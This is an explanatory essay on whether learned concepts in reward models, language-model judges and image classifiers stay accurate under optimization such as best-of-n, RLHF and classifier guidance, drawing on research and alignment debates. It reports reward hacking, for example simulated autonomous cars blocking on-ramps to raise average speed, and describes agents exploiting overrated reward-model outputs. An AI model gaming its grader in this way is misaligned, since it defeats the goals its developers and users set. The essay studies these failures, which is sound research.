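# Do scale and pretraining make learned concepts robust to optimization pressure?

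## What does it mean for a learned concept to survive optimization?

A learned concept is a distinction that a machine-learning model picks up from examples rather than from a written definition, such as the difference between a face and a non-face, or between a helpful answer and a harmful one. Developers then use the concept as a score. A score for helpfulness can select the best of several chatbot drafts or serve as the reward in training the chatbot. Both uses involve a search for high-scoring outputs, which puts pressure on the concept in a way that ordinary use does not. Researchers disagree about how well the concepts in large models hold up under this pressure, and about whether larger models and more training data help.

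Large models learn most of their concepts during pretraining, when a developer trains a neural network on a very large body of text or images with a generic task such as predicting the next word. This training sets the network's weights, the adjustable numbers (often billions) that determine its output. Fine-tuning then trains the network for a shorter time on a smaller, more specific dataset to adapt it to a job such as answering questions.

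Grading is one such job. A reward model gives a response a numerical score. Developers train it on human or AI preferences between responses, then use its scores to train other models or select their outputs. A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to grade or compare answers. Both estimate something that nobody can compute directly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) describes reward models as unavoidably imperfect proxies for goals like correctness, helpfulness and safety. One measure of a judge's imperfection is its false-positive rate, the share of worthless or wrong answers that it accepts as correct.

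An adversarial example is an input altered or built to make a model err, even though its true label is unchanged or obvious to a person. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) traces the first such examples for image classifiers to Szegedy and colleagues in 2013, and adds that the best classifiers were still vulnerable nearly a decade later. Researchers report the damage as an attack success rate, which is the share of the model's correct judgments that become wrong under attack. The standard countermeasure is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked inputs with their correct labels.

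### A score and its target

A model gives an input *x* a score *f*(*x*), which its designers want to track a target *g*(*x*). For a reward model that scores chatbot responses, *g*(*x*) is how helpful the response *x* really is, as people would judge it on reflection. Some disagreement between *f* and *g* is expected, and its importance depends on which inputs they disagree on and how often those inputs occur.

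Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition on this. They start from a base policy, meaning whatever produced the behaviour before anyone optimized it: human-like driving, say, or a language model fresh from fine-tuning. A reasonable proxy is an *f* that correlates with *g* over the behaviour of that base policy:

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{f-\bar f}{\sigma_f}\cdot\frac{g-\bar g}{\sigma_g}\right] > 0$$

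The bars denote averages and the sigmas standard deviations, all taken over the base policy's behaviour. They define reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for *f* ends up with a lower average *g* than the base policy. By design, the definition does not limit how far *f* and *g* may diverge on behaviour that the base policy rarely or never produces.

Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulator shows why. A few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers, *g* is the negative of total commute time, and *f* is average speed. In ordinary driving the two rise together, because faster traffic shortens commutes. But when the researchers optimized the autonomous cars for average speed, the cars blocked the highway's on-ramps. Highway traffic then flowed freely and average speed rose, while the drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never park on an on-ramp,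 so no amount of data on ordinary driving would have exposed the problem.

Average-case robustness is accuracy on typical inputs, and worst-case robustness is accuracy on inputs that someone chose to cause errors. The robustness that optimization requires falls somewhere between the two. The traffic optimizer searched only for high *f*, but if some errors score higher than every other input, that search leads to them too.

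### Three claims that people run together

The sentence "the model has learned what helpfulness is" can mean at least three things:

1. The model represents the concept. Something in its internal workings tracks the difference between helpful and unhelpful answers.
2. A usable readout expresses the concept. A reward model's score or a judge's verdict agrees with people on ordinary inputs.
3. The readout stays right on inputs that some process selected because they score highly.

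None of these guarantees the next. A network could track whether an answer is helpful while its verdict depends partly on something else, such as the answer's length. And matching human raters on ten thousand typical answers is little evidence that a readout will match them on the best-scoring answer out of a billion.

There is little serious doubt that current models represent a great deal about human preferences, and good readouts exist for many purposes. The dispute is mainly about whether those readouts remain accurate when something optimizes against them. Much of the argument about large models goes wrong because one side offers evidence of representation, or of a good readout, and the other side takes it as a claim about robustness to selection.

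### Kinds of pressure

Optimization pressure is a matter of degree: it measures how strongly a process selects inputs for scoring highly. From weakest to strongest, roughly:

1. Ordinary use. People submit inputs for their own reasons, and nothing selects for *f*.
2. Natural distribution shift. The inputs drift away from the training data, as when a classifier meets photographs from a new kind of camera. Nothing selects for *f* here either, but the model is on less familiar ground.
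3. Best-of-*n*. A language model draws *n* responses to the same request, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.
4. Training a policy against the score. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights, over many rounds, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. When the score comes from a reward model that learned from human preferences, the method goes by the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.
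5. Direct search over inputs with access to the scoring model's weights. The searcher can compute how each small change to an input would move *f*, and keep making the changes that raise it.

The ordering reflects which inputs each process can reach. Under ordinary use, an error that affects one input in a million turns up about once per million inputs. A large enough volume of queries can make that a problem even though the error rate stays the same. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) models how such risks grow with the number of queries a deployed system handles.

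Best-of-*n* can make a response at most *n* times as common as it is in the base model, because a response with probability *p* has at most an *np* chance of appearing among *n* draws. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Once training samples an odd response that scores highly and rewards it, the next round produces more like it, and a response that was once extremely rare can become the usual one. Direct search doesn't depend on a base model, so it can find inputs that no person or language model would write.

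The boundaries are not sharp, since best-of-*n* with a very large *n* may apply more pressure than a short training run that penalizes departure from the starting model. The attacker's access matters as well as the method. FAR.AI distinguishes attackers who have only general knowledge of a system (black box) from those who can query it (gray box) and those who have its weights and code (white box). It warns that human researchers have often succeeded with only general knowledge.

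### One error in ten thousand

Suppose one in 10,000 of a chatbot's responses to some request is bad, and the reward model gives that bad response a higher score than every good one. The reward model is otherwise perfect, so on a random sample of responses it is right 99.99% of the time.

Best-of-*n* returns a bad response whenever at least one of the *n* draws is bad. All *n* are good with probability (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, so the chance of a bad pick is

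$$1-(1-0.0001)^n$$

| Number of draws, *n* | Chance that the selected response is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | about 1% |
| 10,000 | about 63% |
| 100,000 | about 99.995% |

The reward model and its average accuracy are the same in every row. If the reward model instead wrongly passed the bad response as acceptable but scored it below every good one, its pass-or-fail verdicts would still be right 99.99% of the time, but best-of-*n* would return a bad response only if all *n* draws were bad. Even with *n* = 2, the chance of that is one in a hundred million. If the bad response kept the top score but occurred only once in a trillion draws, 100,000 draws would turn it up only about once in ten million attempts, though a direct search with access to the weights might still find it quickly.

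Whether a concept survives optimization depends on how common the errors are, how high they score, and whether the particular search can reach them, so a figure like 99.99% doesn't settle the question.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version. They define the reward model's error, ε², as the average of (*f* − *g*)² over the base model's responses. Their bound on how far best-of-*N* falls short of a good comparison policy has one term that shrinks roughly as 1/*N*, because more draws are likelier to include an excellent response, and another that grows as √(*N*ε²), because more draws are also likelier to include an overrated one. If the bad response in the example is worth 0 but scored 1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the good ones are scored exactly right, then ε² is 0.0001. The growing term is then 0.1 at *N* = 100 and reaches 1, the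 whole width of the scale, at *N* = 10,000.

Huang and colleagues show that the growing term reflects a real effect by constructing cases in which the loss grows at about that rate. These cases use responses that are improbable under the base model and turn up only when *N* is large. For a fixed average error, a flaw that affects only one response in *N* can be as large as ε√*N*. The same average can come from many small errors or a few enormous ones, and selection for high scores is sensitive to the difference.

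### Why high scorers are suspect

The example assumes that the bad response scores highest, but there is a general reason to expect something like it. In an auction where every bidder makes an unbiased estimate of an item's value, the winner probably guessed too high, which economists call the winner's curse. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a term coined by the AI alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, extends the point to any search over options with imperfect estimates. Suppose five actions are each worth $10, with estimates that are typically off by $2, and five others each lose $20, with estimates that are typically off by $100. If the errors are unbiased and follow a bell curve, the action with the highest estimate is one of the losing ones about nine times in ten.

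Selection therefore favours the options whose scores are least reliable. For a learned concept, these are probably the inputs least like its training data, and a wider search covers more of them.

Optimization does not always make a proxy useless. The same article gives an example in which *f* and *g* follow a joint bell curve with positive correlation. The input with the highest *f* will have a lower *g* than its score suggests, but picking it is still the best way to get a high *g*. According to the article, nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions under which a proxy fails. For best-of-*n* and some related methods, Khalaf and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the average *g* either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. The worrying case is a rise followed by a fall, a pattern that experiments with reward models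 have found. Overoptimization is the stage past the peak, where raising the score further lowers the target.

Staying close to ordinary behaviour is one protection, and Laidlaw and colleagues quantify it. Write Δ*f* and Δ*g* for the changes in average score and average target when an optimized policy replaces the base policy. They prove that

$$\frac{\Delta g}{\sigma_g} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta f}{\sigma_f}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

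where χ² measures how much more often the optimized policy does what it does than the base policy did. If everything it does is ten times as common as before, χ² is 9; if a thousand times, 999. With a correlation of 0.99, the tenfold policy is guaranteed to improve on the target once its score has risen by about 0.4 standard deviations. The thousandfold policy needs a rise of about 4.5. A better-learned concept can thus tolerate more optimization, but at any correlation short of 1 the guarantee weakens with distance. In their RLHF experiment, which used a larger reward model as a stand-in for *g*, the starting model averaged 16.37 on the target. Training on the proxy alone brought that down to 9.16, while training with a penalty on χ² raised it to 16.94.

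### Edge instantiation

The winner's curse can arise from random error alone. In *Edge instantiation* (Arbital wiki, last edited 2016), Yudkowsky describes a more systematic way for a maximizer to go wrong. He proposes that for most goals people might try to formalize or teach, the highest-scoring outcome lies at an extreme edge of the space of possibilities, and that a person would see it as a very strange instance of the goal or not an instance at all.

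Yudkowsky's example starts with the AI researcher Bill Hibbard, who once considered giving AI systems the goal of making people smile, learned from pictures of smiling humans, in the hope that smiles would stand for happiness. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough maximizer would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. More faces score higher, and smaller faces leave room for more, so the highest-scoring solution makes each face as small as physics permits and resembles nothing in the training pictures.

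Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with observing that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push every unconstrained feature to an extreme value. Yudkowsky therefore denies that the problem is mere ambiguity. Ambiguity alone might lead a system to an odd reading of "smile" by chance, but maximization pushes it towards odd readings. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* cites a related formal result from Skalse and colleagues (2022) that, under certain conditions, omitting any term from a reward function allows the expected proxy reward to rise while the expected true reward falls.

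Yudkowsky expects that ruling out the bad case, for instance by setting a minimum size for a face, would fail because the highest-scoring option left is likely to be at some other edge of what is allowed. Capping the score doesn't clearly help either. If every adequate outcome scores 1 and nothing scores more, a system that maximizes its expected score can still go to extreme lengths to raise the probability of an adequate outcome from 99.9% to 99.99%.

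Yudkowsky presents all this as a hypothesis about advanced agents that search very widely. It is less clear how much it applies to a concept learned by a large pretrained model. Such a model would presumably not mistake a molecular smiley for a happy person, but it may make other mistakes at the edges of the concept, and we don't know whether a realistic search would find them. Chatbots show few signs of trouble in ordinary conversation, where the optimization pressure is weakest. Matthew Barnett noted a year after publishing *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them.

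## Why expect large pretrained models to hold concepts that are hard to game?

Large language models answer everyday moral questions about as sensibly as people do. Optimists' explanation is that a network that learns from an enormous body of human writing and images should come to categorize the world roughly as people do, and they expect more data and a larger network to bring the match closer. If a network's concept of helpfulness were close enough to the human one, an optimizer would have little to exploit, because most answers that scored highly as helpful really would be helpful.

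Different writers defend different parts of this argument, and some of the people who make it have doubts about its last step.

### A value function that people can query

Barnett's 2023 essay about GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, was addressed to researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had long cited the complexity of human values as a reason why alignment is hard. Barnett thought GPT-4's good sense should make the researchers more optimistic.

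Barnett's argument depends on a distinction between understanding values and specifying them. An AI system could fully understand what people care about and still be useless for judging outcomes, because it might lie or say nothing. Specifying values, in his sense, means having a function that openly rates how good any outcome is, about as accurately as an ordinary person would. He believed that GPT-4 was already close to this, since people could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a reasonable answer. He expected that developers could soon query models that handle both images and text and treat the answers as an adequate "human value function". He did not claim that GPT-4 solved the separate problem of getting an AI system to care about that function.

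Barnett compared GPT-4 with examples from older MIRI material. Yudkowsky imagined a person who wishes for his mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building, and a genie that grants the wish by throwing her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares, also of MIRI, used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Both instructions leave out most of what the person wants. GPT-4 fills in the missing parts without help, and Barnett took this as evidence that specifying values is easier than MIRI had suggested.

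Barnett argued that such a function needs to be only about as accurate as a person. He considered a higher standard unreasonable and inconsistent with Yudkowsky's own essay, which describes the problem as capturing the judgments that an ordinary brain already contains.

### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected prediction to be the obstacle, and had thought since 1996 that a superintelligence would obviously be good at predicting what people approve of. He thinks the hard part is getting a particular goal into the system's preferences, and that the complexity of human values matters because it means more has to be got right in training.

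This is an incomplete answer to Barnett, who had separated caring from specifying and claimed progress only on specifying. One participant in the discussion restated his point well by saying that if a model like GPT-4 can identify what is good, a program that points to human values can be very short, because it only has to query the model. Another replied that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good would be just as short, and presumably nobody thinks it would solve any part of the alignment problem. The comparison is fair when it comes to robustness. The stranger has human-level judgment by definition, but a caller who could try a million descriptions of a bad plan would probably find one that the stranger approved.

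Soares objected to the standard itself. He wrote that the hard part is "singling out concepts that are robustly worth optimizing for", which takes more than answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person, such as working out that you should call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. Barnett replied that GPT-4 was aware of much subtler moral questions than that one, and that if ordinary people can single out such concepts, GPT-4 nearly can too. Soares answered that ordinary people can't, at least not directly and not in a form a superintelligent optimizer could safely use. He thought sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by pointing at a process of human reflection and leaving the details to it. He thought pointing at a model's picture of human reflection would probably go worse, because small flaws in the picture would compound into large differences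 in the result.

So the two largely agree about what GPT-4 can do, but disagree about whether human-level judgment is good enough. Barnett thought that a good reward model, together with a solution to the caring problem, would more likely than not be enough for AI systems at a broadly human level. He conceded that he would want more for superintelligence, partly because a human-level specification of values might have "weird bugs" when something optimizes it to the extreme. He hoped that millions of well-aligned human-level systems would help find these bugs.

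Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that the objective has to be more exact as optimization gets stronger. He thought GPT-4 predicts the preferences that people would consciously express after limited thought, because its training rewarded answers that people liked. At present that looks a lot like common sense and mostly works fine, but he expected the old literal-genie problem to come back by another route under stronger optimization.

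Barnett's evidence cannot settle this because it comes from ordinary use, where no process was selecting for situations that GPT-4 would overrate. Suppose a model and a panel of people agreed on 1,000 moral questions in a row. This would show only, with 95% confidence, that the model errs on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such questions. If it erred at that rate and the errors outscored everything else, a search that kept the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates would return an error 95% of the time.

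Two other participants raised versions of this worry. Daniel Kokotajlo described an agent that reads a paper and finds a passage its reward model badly overrates. If the agent aims for whatever the reward model would score highly, it will start producing that passage, even if the text is plainly harmful. David Krueger asked how well vision-language models resist adversarial inputs. He also suggested that the same imperfect values might be safe in a chatbot but unsafe in a robot, because a richer environment offers more ways to exploit the imperfection.

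### Human data, human concepts

Barnett reported what GPT-4 could do. In 2023, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope, who put the chance of AI catastrophe at around 5%, offered an explanation of why trained networks should resemble people. He was responding to an interview with Yudkowsky, who had described the space of possible minds as vast and humanity as one tiny corner of it.

Pope thinks developers can realistically reach only a small part of that space. The brain and the leading AI systems both learn mainly by predicting their surroundings, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning to steer them. Developers arrived at this similar approach mostly by looking for whatever worked well on language, rather than by copying the brain, which suggests that few learning methods work well. The training data narrows the range further, since nearly all of it is human text, much of it from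 Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Katja Grace has made a related argument from image generators, which produce recognizable faces.

The data also affects which goals are easy to teach. Yudkowsky's example of a hard task is copying a strawberry down to the cells without destroying the world. Pope points out that there are roughly no examples of people doing this and very many of people acting on ordinary human values, so we can infer little about how hard it is to teach those values from how hard it is to teach the strawberry task.

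Pope does not claim that the resulting concepts would withstand every attack. He thinks this can't be necessary, because people don't meet that standard either. He expects that some combination of pain, hunger and exhaustion would make any person act badly, however moral they are. In his view, it matters more whether a mind seeks out such inputs or avoids them, and ChatGPT does not go looking for prompts that would make it break its own rules. Pope also rejects the comparison with computer security, where a defence that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none because attackers adapt. Gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights) does not adapt to defeat a training method, so a method that instils good values 99% of the time does not face the same problem.

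This is a good reply to anyone who imagines training as a contest with a hostile mind. But selection can find errors without hostility, as best-of-*n* did in the earlier example of a reward model that is right 99.99% of the time. Pope's remedy for bad behaviour is not to reward it, but he comes close to the same point when he adds that this is not easy, because developers often use learned reward functions "whose exact contours are unknown to their creators".

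His argument is therefore stronger for the values that a model acts on than for a concept used to grade something else. Training a model against a grader rewards whatever the grader overrates, but a model that acts on decent values has no reason to search for inputs that would corrupt them. Alex Turner goes further and argues that a safe agent should not need a grader that is robust to maximization.

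### Concepts that the world supplies

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, bases his optimism more on the structure of the world than on the training data. A box of gas contains an astronomical number of molecules, but predicting how the gas will affect things outside the box takes only a few quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that much of the world can be summarized this way, that very different learners will settle on the same summaries because those are the useful ones, and that most everyday human concepts are summaries of this kind. If he is right, any network good enough at prediction will have something close to the human concept of a tree.

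Wentworth's 2020 essay *Alignment by Default* applies the idea to values. A network that predicts human behaviour well might build an internal concept of what people value, because the concept is useful for prediction. Developers could then fine-tune the network on a fairly small amount of human feedback, and the training might use this existing concept because that would be easier than building a new one. No special alignment technique would be necessary. Wentworth called this plausible but unlikely, and gave it about a 10% chance.

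His doubts include whether human values are a natural abstraction at all and whether fine-tuning would pick out the right concept. Human feedback is an imperfect measure of human values, and a capable network will have other concepts that fit the feedback as well or better, such as what raters tend to approve of. More feedback may not help, because where raters make consistent mistakes, extra data favours the concept that reproduces those mistakes.

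Even a perfectly natural concept might not be hard to game. Temperature and pressure summarize a gas well because gases left alone almost never get into the arrangements for which the summary fails. Something that could place each molecule individually could easily produce those arrangements. The hypothesis gives a reason to expect agreement about situations the world tends to produce, but an optimizer may produce others.

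### Do different networks converge?

If the world supplies the concepts, then networks with different designs and different data should learn similar ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is happening. Its evidence concerns representations, the lists of numbers a network uses to encode each input. Two networks may use different numbers and still place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart. Huh and colleagues report that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between inputs become more similar across the two kinds of model, even though one learns from images and the other from text. They suggest that the networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. The hypothesis is named after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

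Research from 2026 has made the finding less clear. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger and colleagues (2026), tests how much of the growing similarity comes from how it is measured. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes the results. Model size can inflate similarity scores, and so can the way researchers combine scores from different layers. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly shuffled inputs. After the correction, the trend with size largely disappeared for measures that compare the whole arrangement of inputs, but it remained for measures of whether two networks give an input the same nearest neighbours. For example, larger networks might increasingly agree that a robin's closest neighbours are the sparrow and the thrush without agreeing any better about how far away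 each of them is.

However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend, because of how it treats a maximum taken over many layers. They conclude that the growing agreement about neighbours holds up, but that whether the overall arrangement converges remains an open question.

Agreement between networks about neighbours gives the optimistic case some support but leaves two gaps. Researchers measure it on ordinary images and sentences, so it has little bearing on the strange inputs that a search might find. Networks that agree may also share mistakes, and using one model to check another would give less protection if both had converged on the same flaw. Only a comparison with people can show whether the common representation is also the human one.

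### Size and the odd one out

Psychologists can study how people organize concepts by showing them three objects and asking which is the odd one out. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, nearly everyone picks the candelabra, but people disagree about a knife, a table and a candelabra. From enough of these choices, psychologists can work out which things a person treats as similar without asking for numerical ratings.

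Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, ran this test on a wide range of image models. The human answers came from an earlier study of 1,854 kinds of object, in which 5,301 online workers made 1.46 million choices. For each model, the researchers found the two images with the most similar representations and counted the third as the model's choice. Random guessing would match the human choice a third of the time. Because people disagree, even the best possible predictor would match it only about 67% of the time.

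Across all the models, agreement with people was only weakly correlated (0.099) with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, and showed no relationship with the number of parameters. Agreement changed substantially when the training objective varied and the network's architecture was held fixed, but barely changed when only the architecture varied, even though ImageNet accuracy then varied a good deal. The results were similar on two other datasets, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity.

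Training data also mattered, most clearly after Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation that reweights and recombines each model's existing features. On objects they had left out of the fitting, the transformation raised agreement with people's choices. Models trained on captioned images or a very large photo collection had the highest agreement, at 60% to 61.5%, about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the ceiling. Even without the transformation, these models made almost no errors on the triplets where people's choices should be most consistent.

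That last result supports the optimistic view. The models trained on broad data agree with people on the clear cases, and the transformation shows that they contain more human-like structure than their raw similarities reveal. But the improvement seemed to level off with more data. The captioned-image models performed about equally well despite training on anywhere from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that larger datasets would close the remaining gap with people. The models also represented food and animals well, but sports-related and royal objects poorly.

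They suggested giving models extra supervision about human similarity, and later work tried it. According to *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), Muttenthaler and other colleagues used people's odd-one-out choices to adjust a network's representations while preserving the local structure it had already learned. The adjusted network agreed better with people and did better on several vision tasks. People had to supply the information directly, rather than the network getting it through scale.

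### What makes a language model's concepts human-like?

The image models in that study are old, and language models could differ. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested 77 open-weight models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. They asked each model roughly 35,000 questions about 128 everyday objects, such as "which is more similar to a lion: a banjo or a car?" From each model's answers, they built a map that places similar objects close together. They then rotated and rescaled the map to fit a human one as closely as possible, and measured how much of the variation in the human map it explained.

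Larger models matched people better here, but they also tended to differ from smaller ones in other ways. Studdiford and colleagues therefore ran a regression that included all the factors at once.

| Ingredient | Relation to human-likeness on its own | Coefficient with all ingredients included |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | higher with tuning | 0.13 (the strongest) |
| Width of the feed-forward layers | *r* = 0.40 | 0.049 |
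| Width of the embedding | *r* = 0.54 | 0.048 |
| Maximum context length | *r* = 0.35 | 0.042 |
| Number of parameters | *r* = 0.45 | not significant |
| Amount of training text | *r* = 0.33 | not significant |
| Pretraining on images as well as text | none | −0.102 |

A network's width is how many numbers it uses at once to represent a piece of text. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests through fine-tuning, was also the strongest predictor when the researchers repeated the study with 213 words for emotions.

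The table doesn't prove that size has no effect. Wider networks have more parameters, so a regression that holds width fixed removes one of the main ways size could help. Tuning may have its effect by making a model's concepts more human-like, or just by making the model better at answering the question, which would produce a cleaner map of the same concepts. Studdiford and colleagues acknowledge that all of the evidence is correlational.

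Two comparisons count more directly against the idea that larger models match people better. In a later revision of the paper, several open models matched people better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, despite scoring much lower than its reported 90.9 on BIG-Bench Hard, a demanding set of reasoning tasks. FastText, which assigns each word one fixed list of numbers and is tiny compared with any of the language models, also did notably well. Similarity between everyday objects may simply be easy to learn from text, in which case most models learn it early and extra scale adds little.

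Agreement was higher for concrete concepts and for typical members of a category, and lower for words with several meanings. The results for lions and banjos may therefore overstate agreement on helpfulness and harm, which are neither concrete nor simple.

### Categories that match and rankings that don't

An optimizer picks whatever the model ranks highest. A model could therefore match people's judgments exactly about what belongs in a category and still be a poor guide, if it ranks the best members differently than people do.

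Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) measured both things in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They digitized three classic psychology studies from the 1970s, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories and record people's judgments of how typical each item is of its category. A robin, for instance, is a much more typical bird than a bat. They then used an algorithm to sort the items into as many groups as people use, based on the internal representations of more than 40 language models with up to 72 billion parameters.

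The groups matched the human categories fairly well. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. Size did not explain the differences in score. BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter model from an older family that learns by filling in missing words, scored 0.60, as high as or higher than models a hundred times its size. One 7-billion-parameter model reached about 80% of its final agreement with the human categories in the first 10% of training.

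The models did much worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues ranked items by how close each one's representation was to that of its category name, then compared this ranking with the human one. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and reached 0.38 for BERT, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The layers that separated the categories best did worse on typicality than the input layer.

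The paper explains the difference in terms of compression. Any system of categories throws away detail in exchange for simplicity, and Shani and colleagues score the exchange with

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta \cdot D$$

*I*(*X*;*C*) is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is, *D* is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its category, and β sets the weight of *D*. A lower total means a more efficient system. The models' groups scored lower than the human categories at every number of groups tested, and the researchers conclude that models compress aggressively while people keep "inefficient" detail that is useful for flexible reasoning. Some of this advantage probably comes from the method, because the algorithm that forms the models' groups minimizes *D*, and human categories weren't formed that way. The efficiency score also did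 not correlate significantly with performance on a broad test of knowledge.

The typicality result is the more worrying one for anyone who wants to maximize a learned concept, but it covers only distances between internal representations of single words. A model asked directly whether a robin or a penguin is the more typical bird may answer correctly by using information that those distances miss. As with the image models, a poor score on one readout does not show that the model lacks the information.

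### Are human-like models more robust?

All of these studies measure how closely models resemble people on ordinary inputs. The optimistic case also requires that resemblance lead to robustness. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, tested whether it does in 491 image models pretrained on ImageNet. They scored each model against more than 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people.

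Their theory treats learning as communication. A teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions of the form "is it closer to this or to that?" If the student's sense of similarity differs from the teacher's on a fraction ε of such questions, then each answer carries

$$1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits of useful information. With perfect agreement that is 1 bit, at ε = 0.1 it is about 0.53, and at ε = 0.5 it is zero. Beyond that point it rises again, because a student who knows that the answers usually come out reversed can reverse them back. The theory predicts that models which agree with people either very often or very rarely will learn new categories from a few examples better than models in between, and the experiments found this U-shaped pattern.

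More human-like models were also more robust. They were more accurate on drawings, sculptures and sketches of familiar objects, and on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that most ImageNet models misclassify. Both relationships held after the researchers adjusted for each model's ordinary accuracy, so ordinary accuracy alone does not explain them.

This supports the optimistic case, but only under mild optimization pressure. ImageNet-A gives every model the same fixed set of photographs, and nobody searched for the images that a particular model would get most wrong. The test is therefore closer to natural distribution shift than to a search with access to the weights. The theory has the same limit, because ε is an error rate over randomly drawn questions.

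The correlation also doesn't show that human-like concepts cause robustness. Some feature of training could produce both, in which case making a model's concepts more human-like in some other way might not change its robustness. Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe human-likeness as often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary.

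## What comes out when a learned concept is maximized directly?

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, used human faces to answer Yudkowsky's older claim that human value is fragile. Yudkowsky's examples leave one component out of a description of what people want. If the description omits boredom, for instance, the best possible future might be a single perfect moment repeated forever. Grace's answer depends on what happens under much stronger optimization pressure than selecting from a fixed set of photographs can apply.

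Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose hardly looks like a face. Yet image generators do not leave out noses. She showed eight portraits from a website of computer-generated faces, without picking the best ones, and reported that almost none of the site's faces were blatantly misshapen, although she had once seen one made of neon green goo. An adult writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. A network that learns from many examples makes smaller errors, and more data shrinks them further. Grace thought that an AI system that learned her values as well as existing systems learn faces might plausibly carry them out better than she does.

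Soares was unimpressed. He wanted to see the image that a model scores as most face-like, and he didn't expect it to look human.

Several people objected that nobody generates faces that way. One pointed out that "most face-like" could also mean the output at the centre of a generator's range, which is a normal face. Another argued that Soares had an outdated picture of the technology. Diffusion models had by then taken over much of image generation, and this critic claimed that no amount of extra computation would make one produce a monstrous super-face.

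### Sampling and maximizing

Both sides were right about the procedure they had in mind. The website Grace used relied on a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained together. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish those images from real photographs. A diffusion model instead learns to remove noise from corrupted images, so it can turn pure noise into a picture. Both methods train a model to produce each kind of image about as often as it would occur in the training data. If the training data consists of portraits, nearly every output is an ordinary portrait, and no step searches for the image with the highest face score.

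A maximizer searches for the input that gets the highest score from a scoring function, however rare that input is. There are about 10^29,592 possible colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, and nearly all of them look like static. A few million training photographs cover almost none of this space, so a learned scorer's scores for the rest depend on how it happens to extrapolate.

Bayes' rule shows how the two procedures are related. For an image *x* and a label *y* such as "face",

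$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(x)\,p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

A generator samples from the left-hand side. A classifier supplies only *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of the label given the image, so maximizing it ignores *p*(*x*), which measures how common the image is.

Diffusion models can combine the two. In a method called classifier guidance, the diffusion model keeps the image realistic while a classifier pushes it towards a label. A setting *w* controls how hard the classifier pushes, and in the idealized case the system samples images in proportion to

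$$p(x)\,p(y \mid x)^w$$

Suppose that a classifier gives a photograph of a face a probability of 0.98 and a certain patch of static 0.9999, and that the photograph is a billion times as common as the static. At *w* = 1, the system is about 980 million times as likely to produce the photograph as the static. At *w* = 10, it is still about 820 million times as likely. The two become equally likely only when *w* reaches about 1,030, and by *w* = 2,000 the static is hundreds of millions of times as likely as the photograph. If there were many such patches of static, the system would start producing static at a lower *w*. The classifier's flaw is the same at every *w*, but it determines the output only when *w* is large enough to outweigh *p*(*x*).

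The two sides nearly agreed on what happens when a learned concept is maximized directly. The main defender of diffusion models reported that when these models plan actions, turning up the discriminator produces plans that score higher but are less realistic. A critic accepted that staying near typical images works well for faces, but thought this was because faces are already typical. He predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces would produce strange and nightmarish results if a classifier pushed it to generate a face.

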